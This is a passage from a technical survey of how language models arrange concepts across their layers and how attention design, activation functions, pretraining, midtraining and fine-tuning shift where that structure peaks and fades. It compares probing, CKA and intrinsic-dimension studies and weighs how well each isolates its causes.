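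Separation can also fall while the distance between the two groups stays the same, because the large updates in the last layers can increase the spread within each group. At a constant distance, a 39% increase in the total variance within the groups would reduce separation to 0.848 of its former value. This wouldn't affect a probe if the extra variance lay in directions unrelated to the concept.

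### Has the information gone?

There are at least three ways for a concept to fade, and separation can't distinguish them:

| What happens to the concept | Separation | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other differences between texts grow around it | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It remains, but no longer along a single direction | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| The token's vector no longer contains it | Falls | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |

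A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can find curved boundaries between groups. The table applies when both probes have enough training examples, because concepts with little variance are harder to find with few examples. CKA, isotropy and intrinsic dimension don't use labels, so they can't distinguish these cases either.

Cheng and colleagues' results mostly match the first row. Their nonlinear probes detected swapped words, words that didn't fit the sentence, and clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy generally reached its maximum during the peak in intrinsic dimension and then stayed fairly constant. Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also remained accurate after the peak, so a single direction was still enough to read each of those properties.

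Henry found something similar in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, where a concept's direction persists in the later layers. Removing it at any of these layers reduces the final separation by a similar amount. This test measures how texts are arranged, not how the model behaves, so it can't show whether the model still uses the concept.

The word-meaning probes of Lad and colleagues are evidence on the other side, since their accuracy fell in the second half of the model. But these probes were linear, so the sense of the word could have remained in a form they couldn't detect. Training a nonlinear probe on the same activations would test this. Attention may also have already moved the sense to later tokens, where Lad and colleagues would have missed it because they probed the ambiguous word itself. Probing the later tokens would show whether this happened.

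The last token's vector probably loses some information. Nonlinear probes for sentence length became much less accurate from around the start of the peak in intrinsic dimension. But a fall in accuracy doesn't prove a permanent loss, because the probes for individual words lost accuracy and then recovered. The information about words must have been stored in a form the probes couldn't read or have come back from earlier tokens through attention.

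Lad and colleagues speculate that the suppression neurons in the last layers may also delete features built earlier. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás and colleagues found that erasure was more typical of the first half of the model than of the second. A few neurons could still erase specific features, but the model doesn't seem to erase concepts in general before the output.

### The peak depends on the question

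The depth at which structure is clearest varies with the property:

| Property | Where it is clearest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | Early layers | Cheng and colleagues |
| Errors in grammar or sense | Best accuracy reached during the peak in intrinsic dimension, then roughly constant | Cheng and colleagues |
| Sense of an ambiguous word | Near the middle | Lad and colleagues |
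| Similarity of whole texts | Often near the middle | Skean and colleagues |
| Shared meaning across languages | About three quarters of the way through | *Brain-Language Model Alignment* |
| Letter of a multiple-choice answer | After a transition at 53 to 75% depth | Coskun and colleagues |
| Next token, read with the logit lens | Roughly the last fifth | Lombardo and colleagues |

The order fits what each property requires. A model can represent sentence length from token positions, but it can't detect a misplaced word before attention has brought in the words around it. Choosing an answer letter requires evaluating all the options. Whether a property then fades depends partly on whether it helps predict the next token. Grammar usually does, which may be why it stays readable near the output.

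The same pattern appears to some extent among Henry's concepts. In an analysis of 17 concepts in 28 models, the average depth of the peak ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data. A typical model's ordering of the concepts had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.40 with the overall ordering, which means the two orderings agree on about 70% of pairs of concepts.

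The agreement between models on the order of concepts depends partly on which peak is chosen for a concept that has several. With the original seven concepts, the correlation was 0.43 when Henry used the highest peak, but only 0.05 when the choice also took into account the width of the region and how concentrated the variance was.

The type of classifier matters too. Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful representations in the valley after the first peak in intrinsic dimension, not at the peak. They worked mainly with image and protein models, averaged all the tokens of each input and classified it by its nearest neighbours. Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes. In ResNet152, probes could separate the image classes long before an image's nearest neighbours came from its own class, so both teams could be right about where meaning is clearest, each by its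 own measure.

For a property that stays readable, the peak layer can be almost arbitrary. If a probe is 90.0% accurate at layer 12 and 90.2% accurate at layer 27, the peak is at layer 27, but the property was almost as readable 15 layers earlier. A more stable measure is the first layer at which accuracy comes within, say, one percentage point of its maximum. Reporting that layer along with the accuracy at the last layer would show when the property becomes readable and whether it fades.

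## How do architecture and training change where structure peaks and fades?

The way language models arrange texts changes from layer to layer, and these changes follow a similar sequence in models from different developers. Architecture and training can stretch this sequence, flatten parts of it, or change some layers much more than others. The cause of these differences is usually uncertain, because most studies compare released models that differ in many ways at once.

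### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons should use relative depth but also give the number of layers. For example, the final phase of next-token prediction that Lombardo and colleagues found starts at a greater relative depth in models with more layers.

The texts have to be identical across models, because Henry's peaks moved when the texts came from another source. Token positions have to match too, but models split words differently, so the last token of a text may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another. Ending every text with a full stop, as Haim and McNamee did, largely avoids this problem.

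Comparing models of different widths requires the debiased CKA score. With 1,000 texts and random activations, the standard score for two unrelated layers would be about 0.43 in a model with 768 activations per token and 0.80 in one with 4,096, so the wider model's layers would seem more similar to each other even if they weren't.

Ideally, researchers would compare models that differ in only one respect and train each version from several random seeds to see how much varies by chance. Matching size alone isn't enough. The five models that Cheng and colleagues studied are equally deep and wide, yet intrinsic dimension peaked much later in OPT than in the others. OPT also differs from them in its data and training, so we can't tell what caused the later peak.

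### A shared sequence of neighbours

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. They measured neighbourhood overlap between pairs of layers, which is how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours by angle are the same in both layers.

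Across the whole sample, layers at corresponding depths in two models were more alike than layers at different depths, a statistically significant pattern for every pair of models. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, while two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 on average. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none.

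Corresponding layers aren't always at the same relative depth. In the example, layer 10 is 31% of the way through the Llama model, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through the 42-layer Gemma model. Two models can therefore go through the same sequence at different rates, so a concept might peak at different depths even though its place in the sequence is the same.

Shared neighbours aren't necessarily evidence of shared concepts. Many of the early neighbours of the ice-climbing text ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the models may have responded to the same surface feature. Wolfram and Schein found no such feature among the later neighbours. All 24 models are transformers trained to predict the next token, so the study can't show how much of the sequence comes from the architecture and how much from the task.

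### Does the activation function matter?

One common difference between models is in the MLP. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) sets out the two main designs:

plain MLP: output = W_out φ(W_in x)

gated MLP: output = W_out [ψ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

Here x is the token's vector, each W is a learned matrix, φ and ψ are activation functions, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Activation functions are nonlinear, which lets the MLP do more than a single matrix could. Plain MLPs often use GELU, and the most common gated design is SwiGLU. In a gated MLP, a feature has a strong effect only if both W_gate and W_up respond to it.

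*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) followed six models from four families through training. Early on, the MLPs of neighbouring layers in every model came to transform the residual stream most strongly in similar directions. This alignment started at the output and spread back towards the input. It lasted for the rest of training in the GELU models (Pythia and BLOOM) but gradually disappeared in the SwiGLU models (OLMo-2 and TinyLlama).

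The researchers attribute this difference to the activation function, but SwiGLU also adds a gate. *Learning Less Is More* tested a control called GEGLU, which keeps the gate but uses GELU. That paper studies a different problem, in which attention in the upper layers specialises too early in training. The benefit of a remedy for this problem shrank at least as much with GEGLU as with SwiGLU, so the gate caused the reduction rather than the activation function. The gate could also explain the difference in alignment between layers.

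Age is another possible cause. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in recent open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. GELU models therefore tend to be older, to have had less training and to differ in many other ways. The OLMo-2 models were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Pythia. If alignment fades slowly during training in any model, it would have had much more time to fade in OLMo-2.

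This study also measured weights, not how texts are arranged in the model's activations. Two neighbouring MLPs can act on the same directions and still greatly change that arrangement, for example if both push positive and negative reviews further apart. So we can't infer from this study that GELU models have clearer CKA blocks, or that concepts peak at a different depth in them.

### A model without a compression valley

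Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, avoids most of these problems by training models that differ only in their attention design. Each model has about 450 million parameters and was trained with the same optimiser on 10 billion tokens of the same educational web text.

The standard version developed a compression valley, the dip in the middle layers that accompanies massive activations on the first token. Two changes to attention reduced it. The first is a gate:

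gated output = U ⊙ σ(XW)

U is the output of attention, X is the layer's input, W is a learned matrix, and σ turns every number into one between 0 and 1. The gate can therefore shrink any part of attention's output. The second change, residual mixing, gives later layers direct access to information from the start of the model. Attention copies vectors called values from one token to another. In a version of residual mixing called ResFormer, each layer's attention combines its own values with those of the first layer.

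| Model | Attention to the first token | Directions needed for 99% of the variance | Compression valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.258 | 839 | Clear |
| Gated attention | 0.009 | 880 | None clearly visible |
| ResFormer | 0.021 | 854 | Milder |

The numbers are averages over all layers, so the difference in the middle layers is larger than they show. Su suggests that standard models use the first token as a sink to stop tokens from mixing in unhelpful context, and that a gate does this more directly. This fits the experiment in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the valley from LLaMA3 8B by stopping one MLP from writing to the first token. But Su's models learned without a valley from the start, and the gated one predicted text slightly better than the standard one, so models of this size evidently don't need a compression valley.

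The last phase also became longer in some versions. The average similarity between the tokens of a text rises, dips, rises again and finally falls, and Su treats the dip as the start of the last phase. By this definition, the phase starts at roughly 67% depth in the standard model and at roughly 33% in versions that combine gating with mixing of all the attention inputs.

These measures compare tokens within a text, so they don't show whether concepts peak earlier or fade less in the modified models. Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much of the smaller differences, such as 839 versus 854 directions, is due to chance.

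### Families, sizes and a result that disappeared

The clearest contrasts between model families in concept structure come from Henry. In the Qwen 2.5 models, concept separation tends to have two prominent peaks, with dips of 26 to 36% between them. In the Gemma 2 models, the extra peaks stand out by less than 10% of the maximum.

Gemma's faint peaks may be partly due to the method. Removing a single concept direction at its peak had less effect in Gemma 2 than in most other models, but activation patching, which copies whole activation vectors from one prompt to another, recovered the concept almost completely. This suggests that Gemma 2 spreads a concept over several directions, so a measure based on one direction could miss part of its development.

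The families also differ in how concepts fade. In Qwen and Gemma, the effect of removing a concept's direction depends more on the layer than it does in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, where the direction persists. Henry points out that these last three are older models, so this contrast could have the same hidden causes as the one between GELU and SwiGLU.

Model size had no clear effect on whether a model had several peaks. Henry had predicted that the number of peaks would depend on architecture rather than size. Across 26 models, the correlation between size and having several peaks was 0.11, but the 95% confidence interval extended to about 0.47, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The sample also mixes model families, and a trend within one family could cancel out a trend in another.

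Comparisons between individual models don't show a consistent effect of size. Pythia-160M averages 3.1 regions per concept, while the much larger GPT-2 XL averages 1.4. But Bogdan found two peaks for relations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and only one in a 3-billion-parameter model. A better test would use the eight Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which were trained on the same data in the same order. Even among these, larger models generally have both more layers and more activations per layer, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

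Comparisons between released models can be fragile, as one result about attention shows. In multi-head attention, each head computes its own keys and values, which it uses to select tokens and copy information from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values to save memory. The first version of Henry's study reported that 85% of models with multi-head attention were easier to read just past the end of a region than at its peak, compared with 29% of models with grouped-query attention. The difference, across 23 models, was statistically significant (p = 0.022). With 29 models, the figures were 76% and 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.46), and Henry withdrew the claim.

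The percentages and p-values fit counts of 11 out of 13 and 2 out of 7 in the first version, and 13 out of 17 and 6 out of 9 in the second. If those are the counts, adding models can't fully explain the change. The two new grouped-query models could raise that group's count from 2 to at most 4, so at least two of the original seven must have been classified differently when Henry repeated the analysis.

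In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens (2026) made a small comparison of four instruction-tuned models, training 128 linear probes, one per layer, to identify which of 16 kinds of task a prompt contained. The probes could identify spatial navigation and logical reasoning at earlier layers than some other categories. The models differed near the output, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

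With only 16 categories, Bouwens's study had an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models' orderings only if their rank correlation was about 0.65 or higher. In a larger sample, Henry found a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with the overall ordering, which is equivalent to roughly 0.57 on the same scale as the 0.65 threshold. Bouwens's design would often miss an effect of that size.

The exact order of the categories also depended on how Bouwens prepared the activations. The default method gave every coordinate the same mean and spread. The order it produced had a correlation of only 0.29 with the order from raw activations, and 0.10 with the order after rescaling each prompt's vector to length 1. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers. Using more than the 215 prompts, about 13 per category, might make the order less sensitive to such choices.

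### How the pattern forms during pretraining

Differences between finished models may start early in training. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied when each layer of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, reaches its final state. At many points in training, they used linear CKA to compare what each attention block and MLP adds to the residual stream with what it adds at the end of training.

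Early layers approached their final state first in models of every size. Larger models settled sooner overall because more of their later layers settled early. A fifth of the way through training, the average CKA score for MLP outputs was 0.8 in the largest model and around 0.5 in the two smallest. Standard CKA gives wider models higher scores when there are few examples, so the size of this gap depends partly on how many tokens were used to compute each score.

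The architecture partly explains this order. A layer receives the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so its activations keep changing during training until those layers stabilize, even if its own weights are already final.

This does not necessarily contradict *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, in which alignment spreads from the output to the input. That study measured the relation between neighbouring layers' weights, while Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured how close a layer's output is to its final form. The last layers could align with each other first and still take the longest to settle.

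The late layers of small models converge slowly, which makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. If these layers are still changing when training stops, a difference between small and large models in how concepts fade might shrink or grow with more training. Comparing the models at several points in training would show whether the difference is stable.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found three phases of pretraining in OLMo and Pythia models. They recorded the last token of 15,000 texts and measured effective rank:

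effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. Like the participation ratio, it is higher when the variance is more evenly spread. In the first phase, while the learning rate is still rising, the variance quickly collapses onto a few directions. The effective rank then grows by a factor of two to three as the model learns which words tend to occur together in short phrases. In the third phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions again, and the model gets much better at answering factual questions.

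Li and colleagues reproduced these phases in a simple linear model. The phases appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer activations than tokens in the vocabulary, both of which are true of language models. When either condition was missing, the effective rank grew and then levelled off.

These phases can't by themselves explain why structure peaks in the middle of a model. The main analysis used the last layer, but Li and colleagues report the same three phases in intermediate layers. A process that affects every layer could raise or lower the whole curve without moving its peak. The simple model doesn't have multiple layers, so it can't show how structure varies with depth.

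*TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) has a similar problem, because it averages intrinsic dimension over all layers, which removes any information about depth. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial sentences with labelled grammatical and semantic roles, and found abrupt changes during training. The changes persisted when they varied the architecture, and the MLPs affected the stability of training more than its overall course.

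### Changing the objective and freezing layers

The strongest causal evidence about particular layers comes from encoders such as RoBERTa, which use context from both directions and are usually trained to fill in masked words. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) temporarily trained encoders to predict the next token instead, with attention only to earlier tokens.

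The main experiment used a French encoder with 22 layers. One copy trained on predicting the next token for 10 billion tokens of biomedical text, then returned to predicting masked words for 1 billion tokens. Another copy trained on predicting masked words throughout, with the same data and amount of training. The first copy averaged 61.6% on eight biomedical tasks, and the second averaged 58.9%.

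Touchent and de la Clergerie then compared each layer of one model with the same layer of the other. Averaged over layers, 1 − CKA was 0.565, which looks like a large effect of the detour. But two models that both trained on masked words, with the same data in the same order and only different random seeds, had an average of 0.497. Most of the raw difference therefore wasn't specific to the detour. To isolate the detour's effect, the researchers divided the two at each layer:

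ratio(l) = [1 − CKA between detour and masked models] ÷ [1 − CKA between two masked models]

The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the rest of the model. Next-token prediction had changed the early layers far more than chance would. These changes remained even when the final period of masked training was as long as the period of next-token training.

Next, they froze some layers during training, so that their weights couldn't change:

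| Layers frozen | When | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| 0 to 7 | During next-token prediction | 59.3 |
| 8 to 14 | During next-token prediction | 61.2 |
| 0 to 7 | During the return to masked words | 61.2 |

Freezing the early layers during the detour removed most of its benefit, while freezing the middle layers had little effect. The early layers therefore had to change during next-token prediction. Touchent and de la Clergerie didn't freeze layers 15 to 21, so changes there may also be necessary.

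Copying layers 0 to 7 from the finished detour model into the other model slightly lowered accuracy on one task, while copying layers 8 to 14 recovered 35% of the gap, so the benefit wasn't stored in the early layers alone. The later layers had probably adapted to the new early layers, and neither group worked well without the other. A change in one part of a model can therefore affect structure in much later layers, and the effect isn't necessarily easiest to see in the layer that changed most.

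Changing the training data can affect the other end of the model. Midtraining adds specialised text, such as code, to the general data partway through pretraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained models with the Pythia architecture and up to 1 billion parameters. They trained some on web text alone and others on a mixture with 20% code, using the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned both kinds on Python and used linear CKA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning.

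The final layer changed less during fine-tuning in the models that had already seen code, but both kinds of model ended up with similar representations. Midtraining therefore seems to have moved part of this change to an earlier stage of training without greatly altering the result. The effect was weaker when the researchers measured CKA on web text instead of code. A control with different seeds, like the one for the encoders, would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

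### Prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A prompt can change how structure varies across layers without changing any weights. In the multiple-choice experiment by Doimo and colleagues, worked examples in the prompt sharpened the grouping by subject in early layers, while fine-tuning most clearly affected the grouping by answer letter in later layers. A comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version should therefore use the same prompt for both. If only the tuned model gets a chat format's special markers, the prompt and the last token differ as well as the weights.

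Fine-tuning also mainly changed the top layers of the encoder BERT in a 2020 CKA study by Merchant and colleagues, which Touchent and de la Clergerie cite. Diehl Martinez and colleagues cite work by Phang and colleagues (2021) on fine-tuned encoders as evidence that models from the same family stay similar after fine-tuning. These results came from small models trained for narrow tasks, so they may not apply to current chat models.

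Li and colleagues tracked Llama-3.1-8B through three stages of further training: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The effective rank rose during the first two stages and fell during the third. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more math competition problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the model's answers.

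The three stages used different data and always came in the same order, so the training method may not be the only cause. A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The analysis also doesn't show which layers changed most. Lee and colleagues compared base models with reasoning-trained versions layer by layer, but which layers changed most depended heavily on the texts.

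There is even less evidence for concepts. The first version of Henry's study claimed that instruction tuning moves concepts to different depths in different models, depending on how the base model arranges them. The second version withdrew this claim because Henry had not systematically compared base models with their tuned versions.

### Which causes are best isolated?

The table ranks the comparisons by how confidently we can attribute the result to the factor that the researchers had in mind, with the strongest first:

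| Comparison | Factor | What it measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchent and de la Clergerie, frozen layers | Which layers can change | Accuracy on biomedical tasks | Last third of the layers not tested |
| Su | Attention design | Compression and attention sinks | Small models with little training |
| Liu and colleagues | Code in the training data | Change in each layer during fine-tuning | No test of which layers matter |
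| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Model size | When each layer settles | Width and number of layers change together |
| Li and colleagues, further training | Training method | Effective rank | Data and order of stages also matter |
| *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* | Activation function | Alignment of MLP weights | Data, age and length of training also differ |
| Henry and Bouwens | Model family | Concepts or task categories at each layer | Almost everything differs |

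The only studies in the table that track concepts or categories across depth are in the last row, where the cause is least certain. Su has released the models with different attention designs, so some of the models needed for a better test already exist. Researchers could run the same labelled texts through the standard and gated versions and plot separation at every layer. If the peaks stayed in place, the compression valley would have little to do with where concepts are clearest. If they moved, repeating the training with other seeds would show whether the gate was responsible.
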